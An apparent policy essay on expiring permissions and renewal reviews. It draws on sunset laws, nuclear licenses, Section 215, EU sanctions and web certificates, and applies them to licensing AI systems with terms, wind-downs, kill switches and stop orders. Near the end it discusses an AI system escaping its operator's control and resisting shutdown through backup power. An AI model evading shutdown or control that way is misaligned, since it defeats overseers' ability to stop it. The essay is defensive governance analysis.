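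The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was late in reviewing the licenses of the two working reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City. The licenses reached their end dates in 2013 and 2015, but were extended automatically because the owner had applied for renewal in time, so both reactors kept running. New York State fought the renewal with its own lawyers and experts. In a 2017 settlement the owner agreed to close both reactors by 2021, and the NRC then issued shortened renewals. The state, a well-funded opponent, got more from the process than the regulator had asked for. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on renewals within a year, which will limit delays but leave less time for such challenges.

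#### The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission

Texas applies expiry to government bodies. Under a 1977 law, a state agency ceases to exist on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. The commission that reviews the agencies has ten legislators and two members of the public. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the procedure:

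1. The agency writes an evaluation of itself, which the commission publishes.
2. The commission's own staff study the agency, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report with recommendations.
3. The commission holds a public hearing at which the agency responds and anyone may testify.
4. The commission votes on what to recommend at a second meeting.
5. The legislature passes a bill to continue the agency, or the agency closes, with up to a year to finish its business.

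Unlike in an ordinary audit, the staff first ask whether Texas still needs the agency. They have about sixteen months in the current round of reviews.

By the Sunset Advisory Commission's own figures in *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, 603 reviews since 1977 have led to the abolition of 42 agencies and programs. Another 54 ended as separate bodies but passed their work to others, bringing the total to about 16 percent of reviews. This rate understates the risk for bodies that can be abolished, because the reviews include bodies that the legislature can't abolish this way. Nine of the twelve bodies under review in 2024 and 2025 were of that kind, according to the commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). One of the other three, the Texas Lottery Commission, closed.

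Reviewers had found the Texas lottery commission too passive in critical functions and without a clear vision for its future. The legislature abolished it by not passing its renewal bill. Texans can still buy lottery tickets because a separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and scheduled another, limited review for 2028–29.

Expiry also means that the agency, rather than its critics, needs a bill to pass. McNeely (1994), in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*, points out that killing a bill is much easier than passing one. Agencies and their allied lobbyists can normally stall reforms in committee, but an agency about to expire needs a bill to survive, and its critics can attach demands to that bill. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission says that 80 percent of its recommendations since 2001 have become law.

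#### Other states

Most states that copied the idea got less from it. Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. South Dakota had already suspended its law in 1979. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) describes a 2001 survey in which 32 of the 45 states that responded had tried regular sunset reviews, and half of those had given them up. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) uses a narrower count, in which only five states had repealed their laws by 2010, though others had stopped using them. Florida repealed its law in 2011.

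The head of GAO, the federal audit office, wrote in about 1979 that Alabama's legislature had to vote on ending so many agencies that it could not seriously review even a small share of them. In South Carolina, auditors did the reviews but legislators rarely acted on them. Over twenty years the auditors completed 117 reviews and recommended ending 15 programs or agencies, but the state ended only two minor ones. In 1998 legislators dropped the reviews because they cost far more than they saved.

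Baugus and Bose also compared results in eleven states. The states ended 104 of the 505 boards or laws they reviewed, but 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small committees. Without Ohio, the share is 25 of 231, or about 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none of the 48 bodies they reviewed. In a small sample of reports, seven of the twelve renewals came with significant changes, so counting only terminations misses much of the effect.

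It is doubtful that all this work saves money. The Texas commission says it returns $17 for every dollar the state gives it. But Baugus and Bose cite a study by Jonathan Waller, who found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. They suggest that inefficient states may have been more likely to adopt the laws and then caught up with the others, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether this happened.

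### Lapsed

Congress put an expiry date on Section 215 of the Patriot Act when it passed the law in 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The section let the FBI obtain a court order for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Congress renewed it nine times, counting extensions of a few weeks or months.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act had an expiry date, so Congress had to vote on renewing it, but in several of those votes many members didn't know what they were approving. From 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to use the section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom and when. The government prepared a classified description of the programme for legislators before the 2011 renewal, but the House Intelligence Committee didn't pass it on to other House members.

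Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed the program in 2013. A federal oversight board with access to classified files then reported finding no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress let the section lapse for a day in June 2015, then restored it in a form that ended the NSA's bulk collection. The board later reported that the replacement program had cost $100 million over four years and had twice produced information the FBI did not already have. The NSA had stopped using it by then.

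The section expired again on March 15, 2020. The House had passed a renewal, and in May the Senate passed a version with stronger privacy protections, but Trump threatened a veto and the House gave up. The lapse was only partial. The FBI could still use the old power in investigations that had begun before the deadline and for offenses committed before it, so the power could take years to end. For new cases, the law went back to a narrower version from before 2001.

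The *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* of 2015 lapsed even though hardly anyone wanted it to. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. Its ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown over the budget. Congress has since revived it through temporary spending bills. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension runs out on December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

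Support for a long renewal is broad. A House committee voted unanimously for one, and in November Starks (2026) reported, in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, that major business groups wanted ten more years in the annual defense bill. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul said he would support a long renewal if it included his amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, a demand that has little to do with whether the law works.

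The practical harm seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new companies from joining, and said the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. A law that protects voluntary cooperation can lapse with little immediate effect because the companies already have the habit and the contacts, whereas hospitals would notice at once if they lost a diagnostic system.

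### Renewal as leverage

Paul has more bargaining power because the law expires. If it were permanent, he could block changes to it but couldn't demand something in return for letting it continue. The European Union has given each member government the same kind of bargaining power.

In July 2014 the EU imposed economic sanctions on Russia over its actions in Ukraine, and since 2015 the governments have renewed them every six months. Renewal requires unanimity. Suppose each of the 27 governments is 99 percent likely to agree on any given occasion, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is

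0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.76,

so roughly one renewal in four would meet an objection. By the end of 2025 they had renewed the economic sanctions more than twenty times without a lapse, which suggests that governments used the threat of refusal to bargain.

Hungary was the most open about using the renewal of EU sanctions on Russia to win concessions. In January 2025 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held up the renewal until the European Commission gave him assurances about the security of energy supplies. In March a separate list of sanctioned people and companies came up for renewal, and the other governments agreed to remove several people from it to get Hungary's consent. A single government could never have repealed the sanctions, but twice a year it could demand something in return for renewing them. The short term was supposed to keep the sanctions tied to Russia's conduct, and it did force governments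 to consider them regularly, but much of the negotiation was about what Hungary wanted.

The danger grew when the EU considered lending Ukraine money backed by about €210 billion of frozen Russian central bank assets. If one government let the freeze lapse, Russia could reclaim the assets while the loan was outstanding. In December 2025 the EU therefore kept the assets frozen using emergency economic powers, which need only a qualified majority, despite opposition from Hungary and Slovakia. Leaders then failed to agree on the loan and decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead, but the assets stayed frozen.

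The governments reversed the default for those assets, which now stay frozen until the governments decide to release them. Most other sanctions still expire every six months unless renewed. The change removed both the holdout's leverage and the regular review. It also showed that people who find an expiry date too risky may change the rule instead of accepting a lapse, and that the change may need fewer votes than a renewal.

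Officials can use a license to threaten a company even when renewal is years away and refusals are rare. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that television stations could face action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC took Kimmel's show off the air for several days. The next round of television renewals was not due to begin until 2028, and the FCC had almost stopped refusing them.

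### The Second Bank of the United States

Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 for twenty years. It was a private company in which the federal government owned a fifth of the shares and appointed five of the 25 directors. It held the government's deposits, and people could pay taxes with its notes. Its size let it influence how much state banks could lend. An earlier national bank also had a twenty-year charter, which Congress refused to renew in 1811 by a single vote in each chamber.

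Nicholas Biddle, a Philadelphia lawyer and editor, became the Bank's president in 1823 and ran it well by most accounts. In December 1829 the new US president, Andrew Jackson, questioned whether the Bank was constitutional and whether it had provided a sound currency. Its charter had more than six years left, but Biddle started campaigning for the Bank.

Some of the campaign was ordinary advocacy. A House committee defended the Bank in 1830, and Biddle paid to reprint its report and distribute it nationwide, along with friendly articles and pamphlets. Government-appointed directors later calculated that the Bank had spent about $80,000 on printing in two years, when a laborer might earn a dollar a day.

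The Bank also lent to people who could influence the decision, including dozens of members of Congress. A New York newspaper, the *Courier and Enquirer*, received about $50,000 in loans and went from attacking the Bank to supporting it. Daniel Webster, one of the Bank's leading defenders in the Senate, was also its paid lawyer. In December 1833 he wrote to Biddle that his retainer had not been "renewed, or refreshed, as usual". Biddle maintained that the loans were sound business, and some probably were, but outsiders could not tell which ones were bribes.

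The Bank also lent more to the wider public. Its loans rose from about $42 million at the end of 1830 to about $70 million in May 1832. Jackson thought the Bank was trying to make so many people dependent on it that Congress wouldn't dare close it. Historians who defend Biddle attribute the growth to strong demand for credit in those years. Both explanations could be right, because closing a business becomes more painful as it grows, whether or not its managers intend that.

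In January 1832 Biddle applied for a new charter, four years early. Jackson was running for re-election against Henry Clay, and Clay and Webster argued that he wouldn't dare veto the bill before the election. A House committee examined the Bank in Philadelphia, and the majority condemned it and the minority defended it. Congress then passed a fifteen-year renewal by 28 to 20 in the Senate and 107 to 85 in the House. Jackson vetoed it on July 10, attacking the Bank as an unconstitutional monopoly that served the rich and foreign shareholders. The Senate voted 22 to 19 to override him, well short of two-thirds.

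Biddle thought the message was so extreme that it would hurt Jackson, and the Bank circulated 30,000 copies of it. Jackson won the election by 219 electoral votes to Clay's 49. He then stopped placing federal money in the Bank and used selected state banks instead. Losing the deposits forced Biddle to call in some loans, but he deliberately called in more than he had to. He wrote to a colleague in January 1834 that only "evidence of suffering" would have any effect in Congress. Merchants failed, and many blamed Biddle. In April the House resolved by 134 to 82 that Congress should not renew the charter.

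The federal charter of the Second Bank of the United States expired in March 1836. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, had obtained a state charter from Pennsylvania a few weeks earlier, and the Bank operated under that until it failed in 1841. It lost its federal privileges and its role in federal finance, but kept its buildings, managers and loans. An AI company that lost permission to run its model in one country might likewise move the model to another.

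Biddle won majorities in both chambers but lost because renewing the charter also required Jackson's approval. Had the charter been permanent, Jackson would have needed Congress to repeal it, and Congress supported Biddle. In the attention model, the default matters only when nobody examines the question. Here everyone was examining it, but the default decided the outcome because the people whose consent was necessary disagreed. Suppose three bodies must all agree to act, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of favoring the Bank. Renewal succeeds with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, while repeal succeeds with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so a permanent charter would survive more than 99 percent of the time.

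The cybersecurity law lapsed for the same reason, although most legislators supported it. Requiring several bodies to agree makes it harder for a persuader to control the decision, but it also causes permissions to lapse for reasons unrelated to safety.

### What went with real scrutiny

Reviewers were most thorough where they had staff who did not work for the body under review. The Texas commission has such staff, but Alabama's legislators, who faced the same kind of deadline, had too few. In the WLBT case, the church's volunteers supplied evidence that the FCC had not gathered, and New York's experts did similar work on Indian Point. South Carolina shows that good staff are not enough, because someone with the power to refuse renewal must also be willing to act on their reports.

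A written case for renewal helped when it made claims about the current term that could be proved wrong. Texas staff publish findings that the agency can dispute in public. The Iran notice gives only one reason, which would apply almost equally in any year. The NRC's copied passages fall in between, because the application was detailed but readers couldn't tell whether staff had tested it. Secrecy weakened the renewals of Section 215. Legislators had access to a written case in 2011, but many of them never saw it.

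Officials also refused renewal more readily when something else could do the job. Texas had a licensing department ready to run the lottery, Jackson had the state banks, and the FBI had grand jury subpoenas and the older version of the law. After 1996, by contrast, the FCC could no longer compare a rival applicant with the incumbent when deciding whether to renew a broadcast licence. The alternative doesn't have to be good. Some historians blame Jackson's reliance on state banks for part of the financial panic of 1837, though others stress events abroad.

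Low dependence on a law or licence probably matters most in whether renewal fails, though it is hard to separate from having an alternative. Presidents let emergencies lapse when no active sanctions relied on them. Congress gave up Section 215 after the oversight board had shown how little the phone records contributed. By contrast, refusing to renew a nuclear plant's licence would remove a large share of a region's electricity, so the regulator wins conditions but almost never refuses.

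Eight cases can't show which of these conditions caused the scrutiny. People wrote about most of them because something unusual happened, and every major refusal also involved a determined opponent of renewal, such as Jackson, who had his own reasons. Dependence may explain the other conditions, since officials who can refuse without serious disruption have more reason to hire staff and look for substitutes. Dependence also tends to grow from one term to the next, as it did among the Bank's borrowers. If a hospital has used one AI system for ten years and has let go the people who used to do that work, its regulator will be in roughly the NRC's position. The regulator could still demand repairs, but it would find it very hard to let the permission lapse.

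## Choosing the term, the wind-down and the test for renewal

An American nuclear reactor can run for 20 years between license renewals, while a German train driver must press the dead-man's pedal at least every 30 seconds. The right term for an AI system lies somewhere between these and depends on how carefully reviewers would examine the system at each renewal.

### How long a term should last

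Imagine that a danger appears at a random moment, perhaps because an update has changed how a model behaves. Reviews come every *T* months, and each has the same chance *d* of catching the danger, whatever happened at earlier reviews. The next review is *T*/2 months away on average. Catching the danger takes 1/*d* reviews on average, so another 1/*d* − 1 terms go by after that next review. The danger therefore lasts for an average of

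*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) months.

| Chance that a review catches the danger | Monthly reviews | Quarterly reviews | Yearly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 20% | 4.5 months | 13.5 months | 54 months |
| 5% | 19.5 months | 58.5 months | 234 months |

Monthly reviewers can be much less careful than yearly ones and still do better. If each yearly review has a 50 percent chance of catching the danger, monthly reviews do better even with a 20 percent chance each. They do worse only if that monthly chance, *d*, is below 1/18.5, or about 5.4 percent.

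An office could fall that low even if its staff work as hard as before. Suppose they do enough work in a year to have a 50 percent chance of catching a danger, and they spread that work evenly over twelve monthly reviews. Each review then has about a 5.6 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.5^(1/12)), and the danger lasts 17.3 months on average, instead of 18 with one yearly review. Time lost to reopening files and writing reports could wipe out that small gain. Shorter terms therefore help much only if the office does more examining in total.

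The formula also assumes that reviewers who miss a danger once may still catch it next time. If they have no test that could reveal a particular danger, reviewing more often won't help them find it. Short terms also have a political drawback, since they give holdouts more chances to demand something in return for their consent.

Website security certificates are moving to very short terms. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site, and browsers warn visitors away when the certificate has expired. The first industry rules let certificates last five years. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which certificate issuers and browser makers passed with no votes against, cuts the maximum from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Lifespan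 reduction for TLS certificates* (2025).

The forum's main reason also applies to AI. A certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely those facts are to have changed. But with shorter terms, an organization with 1,000 certificates will go from about 920 renewals a year to about 7,800, or more than 20 a day. Few will do that by hand, and the forum expects better automation as a side benefit.

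Automatic renewal works for website certificates because software can check that an applicant controls a web address, but software can't replace a person's judgment that an AI system is safe for another term. A 47-day term for hundreds of AI systems would also push a regulator toward automatic renewal, and the systems would then run by default again.

A permission can also expire because something has changed. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes this idea from aviation, which has detailed rules on when a change requires a company to requalify its software tools. The paper proposes that every AI governance document state which events end its validity, when it expires regardless, and who must start the new review. It finds that no current document does all three. That may be a little harsh on the EU's certificates for high-risk AI, which have an end date and require a new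 assessment after a substantial change.

One AI developer's framework combines a date with an event, calling for testing every three months, or sooner if a model's performance rises sixfold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives it 90 percent for testing frequency but notes that the framework should be more specific about which tasks count as performance. Otherwise, the developer could pick tasks on which its models improve slowly. Somebody also has to notice the event, so events should be able to shorten a term but not lengthen it.

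### What an unwanted lapse costs

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, a security certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile network. The software failed, and all of O2's 25 million direct customers lost data services, as did customers of other companies that used its network. At times people couldn't make calls either. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, reported in *O2 network outage* (2019) that Ericsson had written the certificate into the code and that nobody had told O2 it was a risk. Engineers needed about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored services in stages because reconnecting everyone at once could have overloaded the network. The outage lasted almost 23 hours.

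The certificate expired without anyone deciding that it should, and the machine stopped. Nobody had judged the network unsafe, so the stop protected no one. A regulator could prevent such accidents by publishing every expiry date and sending repeated warnings, but fewer permissions would then lapse through neglect, which would weaken the dead-man's switch. Slow recovery is harder to prevent. An official who forgets to sign on Friday might be able to sign on Saturday, but the system's users could need much longer to get back to normal.

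Such stops will become more disruptive. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, write that AI is becoming essential to running the power grid, transportation and communications in the United States. They expect it to displace workers, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. Data centers also depend on electricity, water and telecommunications, so if a lapse caused a blackout, the operators might need the grid to restart the AI system that ran it.

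A developer whose model stops also loses business if its rivals' models keep running, and customers might move quickly. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, from the research firm Gartner, advised affected companies to choose replacements and listed models from OpenAI and Google among the options.

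The safety case for refusing renewal is weaker when users move to a rival system. If 70 percent of a stopped system's users switch to an equally risky rival and the rest stop using AI, the refusal removes only 30 percent of the risk. If the rival is twice as risky, total risk rises by 40 percent. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes AI companies using the same reasoning to justify racing ahead, saying that others would build the technology more dangerously.

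If the rival also needs renewal, it can see from a refusal that it could be next, and customers have less reason to switch to a system that may also lapse. Renewal rules would therefore work best if they covered every leading developer on the same terms. A single expiry date would make the competition fairest, but it would also give the authority's staff all their work at once and make a missed deadline more harmful. Staggered dates under a single standard seem better. Neither arrangement deals with a rival in a country that has no such rule.

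### When nobody believes a refusal

Let *H* be the harm that an unsafe system would do in one term and *C* the loss from stopping the system. An authority that simply weighs one against the other will refuse renewal only if the chance that the system is unsafe is greater than *C*/*H*. As people come to depend on the system, *C* rises, so this threshold rises too, long before the authority has to refuse anyone.

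In the first year of a hospital AI system with *H* = 1,000, the hospital could return to its old methods at a cost of 10, so the authority would refuse renewal if the risk were above 1 percent. Ten years later, the staff who knew the old methods have left, and stopping would cost 300. The authority would then accept a risk of up to 30 percent, even if its published rules still required 99 percent confidence.

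The company can do the same calculation, so it knows that officials who refuse renewal over a 5 percent risk would be accepting a loss of 300 to avoid an expected loss of 50. It therefore has little reason to fix the fault before the deadline. Officials can announce that they will be strict, but the hospital's patients will still need the system on the last day.

Stricter wording doesn't help, because the threat fails when *C* is too high. *C* is easiest to keep low when a system is first installed, since the old procedure still exists and the staff still know it. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some health technology leaders now design an AI tool's kill switch before they launch it. Pendleton and colleagues likewise want safeguards in place before reversing course becomes too costly. An authority could require a tested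 plan for living without the system before it first grants permission, and check the plan again at every renewal.

### Stopping in stages

A staged wind-down lets a lapsed system do less and less until it stops. For a system that recommends drug doses, it might work like this:

1. Thirty days before the end of the term, the authority warns every hospital, and staff rehearse the manual procedure.
2. On the end date, the system stops taking new patients and loses its internet access.
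3. For the next seven days, it finishes the cases it has already started, and a pharmacist approves each dose.
4. On the seventh day, it stops completely.

The wind-down timetable has to run automatically, and only a full renewal should be able to interrupt it. If an official can add another week to step 3, the wind-down becomes an unannounced extension. The wind-down gives a refused system seven more days, so the system should lose its most dangerous abilities on the first day. If the authority refuses renewal because it has found a serious danger, it should skip the wind-down and accept the disruption.

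Separate permissions would make the stages easier to enforce. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI chips could require a license for particular actions, such as very large training runs, which could be time-limited and depend on the developer passing an audit. The permission for risky work could then lapse while ordinary use continued.

A grace period keeps the system running at full capacity for a short time after the deadline. It protects users when an official is ill or a signature gets lost, but people soon treat the end of the grace period as the real deadline. If an authority used a seven-day grace period after every 30-day term, it would hold about ten reviews a year instead of twelve. Limiting each system to one grace period a year would preserve most of the protection. The grace period should never apply after a refusal to renew.

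#### An older system held ready

Another way to make stopping less disruptive is to keep a less capable system that can take over. The June withdrawal was a mild test of this. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abruptly, but its other models kept working. Customers could fall back automatically on an older model.

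Gartner says the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few organizations could have built much around it, so we can learn little from the episode about stopping a system that people have used for years. Gartner also warned companies not to accept the automatic replacement for every task. A weaker model could be good enough for some work, but work that depended on the newest model's abilities might have to go back to people.

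A standby system costs money to run, secure and test. It needs its own valid permission with a different end date. It may also share the fault that led to the refusal to renew, if the fault came from the developer's training methods or poor security. Standby staff don't share those faults, but hospitals would have to pay for them to practice work that a machine normally does.

#### Practice shutdowns

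ControlAI proposes regular fire drills for AI, such as a full shutdown of all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It compares them with the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which both sides test with hourly messages so that it will work in a crisis.

Google has used something similar on its own software. Chubby, a service that helps other Google programs coordinate, failed so rarely that engineers began building programs that couldn't work without it. Google therefore took it down deliberately in any quarter when it hadn't already failed often enough. The planned outages exposed careless dependencies soon after engineers created them. Google's *Emergency Response* describes the wider practice, in which reliability engineers break systems on purpose, watch how they fail and fix the weaknesses they find.

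A five-minute shutdown would be enough to show whether the off switch works and whether some forgotten program crashes without AI. It wouldn't show whether a hospital could manage for a week, because staff can wait out five minutes without trying the manual procedure. O2's engineers needed 12 hours just to find a fix. If a drill stops everything at once, everything also restarts at once, which could cause the overload that O2 avoided by restarting in stages.

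Longer drills in one region or company at a time would teach more. They would also do harm in places that depend on AI, and officials would have to defend a drill that delayed somebody's treatment. But drills matter most in those places, because a hospital that can't manage a planned day without AI won't cope if the system's permission to run isn't renewed.

### Remedies for rubber-stamping

Even if officials can accept the consequences of refusing renewal, they still have to examine the file. Five remedies could help, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

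The best evidence is for **planted test cases**, and it comes from airports. Some baggage scanners occasionally add a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The scanner records whether the security officer spots it and immediately shows the officer the result. Seeing threats more often should help officers spot real ones, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The airport also gets a score for each officer.

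Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at a European airport over four years. They compared officers' scores on these images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Officers passed 79 percent of the covert tests, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing. The scores therefore partly reflect officers' ability to detect real items, although the study doesn't show that planting images made anyone more vigilant.

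The scores needed about 100 planted images per officer to distinguish stronger officers from weaker ones with the minimum acceptable reliability. They needed 214 on average to reach the level that the researchers recommend before a score affects someone's job.

No renewal official will see that many. If an authority made 480 decisions a year and added one planted file for every ten real ones, it would get 48 results a year for the whole office. That is plenty to expose an office where nobody reads the files, but far too few to compare one official with another.

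Test cases must also look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 officers examine 600 images from an airport. In almost one image in six, the threat was easier to spot because it lay at an odd angle to the other items. The effect was small, and the researchers estimate that without it officers would have missed 12.8 percent of planted threats instead of 11.7 percent. Inventing a believable unsafe AI system would be harder than adding a gun to an X-ray image. If officials use AI to summarize the files, it may detect a fake before they do.

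Planted cases also become less useful over time. In the data from Buser and colleagues, the number of images needed for minimum reliability rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, as officers' scores approached the maximum. The officers may have become more skilled or may just have learned the images. The researchers also warn that planted images can't replace covert tests, because an officer who learns that a bag contains no planted threat may assume that it contains no threat at all.

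The main cost is labor. If a review takes three weeks of one person's time, 48 planted files a year would occupy about three full-time staff, not counting the specialists who design the faults.

**New reviewers** would make successive decisions more independent of each other. In the earlier example, a new board every month would cut a system's chance of getting twelve renewals in a row from about 90 percent to about 54 percent.

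The evidence for rotating reviewers is indirect. Doctors became less responsive to repeated reminders, but their response to a new alert didn't decline over the months, which suggests that an official who hasn't seen a file before may read it better. But new reviewers also know less. If they catch a danger 30 percent of the time instead of 50, yearly reviews would take an average of 34 months to catch it instead of 18. Replacing a third of the reviewers each term would be a reasonable compromise, and it would make it harder to win over a majority once and keep it.

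Requiring a new case for each renewal would stop officials from relying on last year's file. The ballot that shortens the lifetimes of web certificates also cuts how long an issuer can reuse its proof that an applicant controls a web address, from 398 days to 10. An AI authority could likewise accept only evidence from the current term. It could also require officials to name the result that would have made them refuse.

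The rule has to apply to the evidence, not just the wording, because an AI system can reword an old file in seconds. Companies would have to pay for repeated tests and would learn nothing new from some of them. The Texas reviews and the copied passages in the reports on nuclear licenses suggest that independent staff matter more than fresh wording.

**A renewal test that gets stricter with capability** requires stronger evidence of safety from systems that could do more harm. If an authority accepts a 10 percent chance that a system is unsafe, and the next version could do ten times the harm, it should accept only a 1 percent chance for that version to keep the expected harm the same. Saparning would let regulators suspend or revoke a certificate when they raise the threshold, so a company couldn't keep relying on an old one until it expired.

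No authority has used a renewal standard that rises with capability for long enough to show whether it works. Such a standard depends on measuring capability, and a developer that wants a lower bar may test its system badly or without its best tools. A higher bar also gives the system and the company a stronger motive to influence the decision, and it has no effect if no one reads the renewal file.

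**A limit on renewals** is the only one of these remedies that is certain to limit how long an undetected danger can continue under one permission. If an authority can renew a yearly permission no more than four times, no system can run for more than five years under that permission, even if reviewers never notice a problem.

The evidence for a limit is the thinnest, and its drawbacks may be the largest. It retires safe systems along with unsafe ones, and it replaces a system people have watched for five years with one they hardly know. A company could get around the limit by making small changes and calling the result a new system. Governments may also abandon the limit when it starts to cause problems, as the EU abandoned the expiry date on frozen Russian assets. A limit makes most sense for systems that have a successor under test before the final term begins.

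### A stop order for the middle of the term

Even if reviewers catch every danger (*d* = 1), the formula gives *T*/2, so a danger would last an average of six months under yearly terms and could last twelve. A renewal rule therefore also needs a stop order that can be used between reviews.

Combining monitoring with regular reviews helps more than slightly improving either one. Suppose monitoring has the same chance of catching a danger at every moment and would lead to a stop order after ten months on average. Yearly reviews that each catch half of dangers would take 18 months on average by themselves. If the two work independently, using both would end the danger after about six and a half months on average.

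Web certificates have long used both revocation and expiry dates. An issuer that discovers certain problems must revoke a certificate within 24 hours, but the CA/Browser Forum says that issuers don't always do so on time and that browsers can't always find out whether a certificate has been revoked. It calls expiry dates "incredibly reliable" because the browser only needs to read the date. Revocation can end a certificate early, and the expiry date limits the damage if revocation fails.

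Stop orders against AI may be even less reliable. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup generators could keep it going. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it.

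A chip that needed a new license to keep running would stop when its current one ran out, even if it had its own generator. An official could therefore order a stop by canceling all further licenses, and the chips would shut down without the operator's cooperation.

The law must also define what justifies stopping a system before its term ends. Saparning lists serious incidents, false or incomplete evidence, and changes that take the system beyond its approved scope. Each suspension would go into a tamper-evident public log, so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) advises organizations to plan for a shutdown, and a hospital that has rehearsed for a lapse in permission already has such a plan.

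A stop order should also cancel the permission instead of pausing it, so that the system stays off until someone examines the new evidence and signs again. If lifting the order restored the rest of the term, the company could press officials every day to lift it, and the original renewal would still count as approval of a system that had since proved dangerous.
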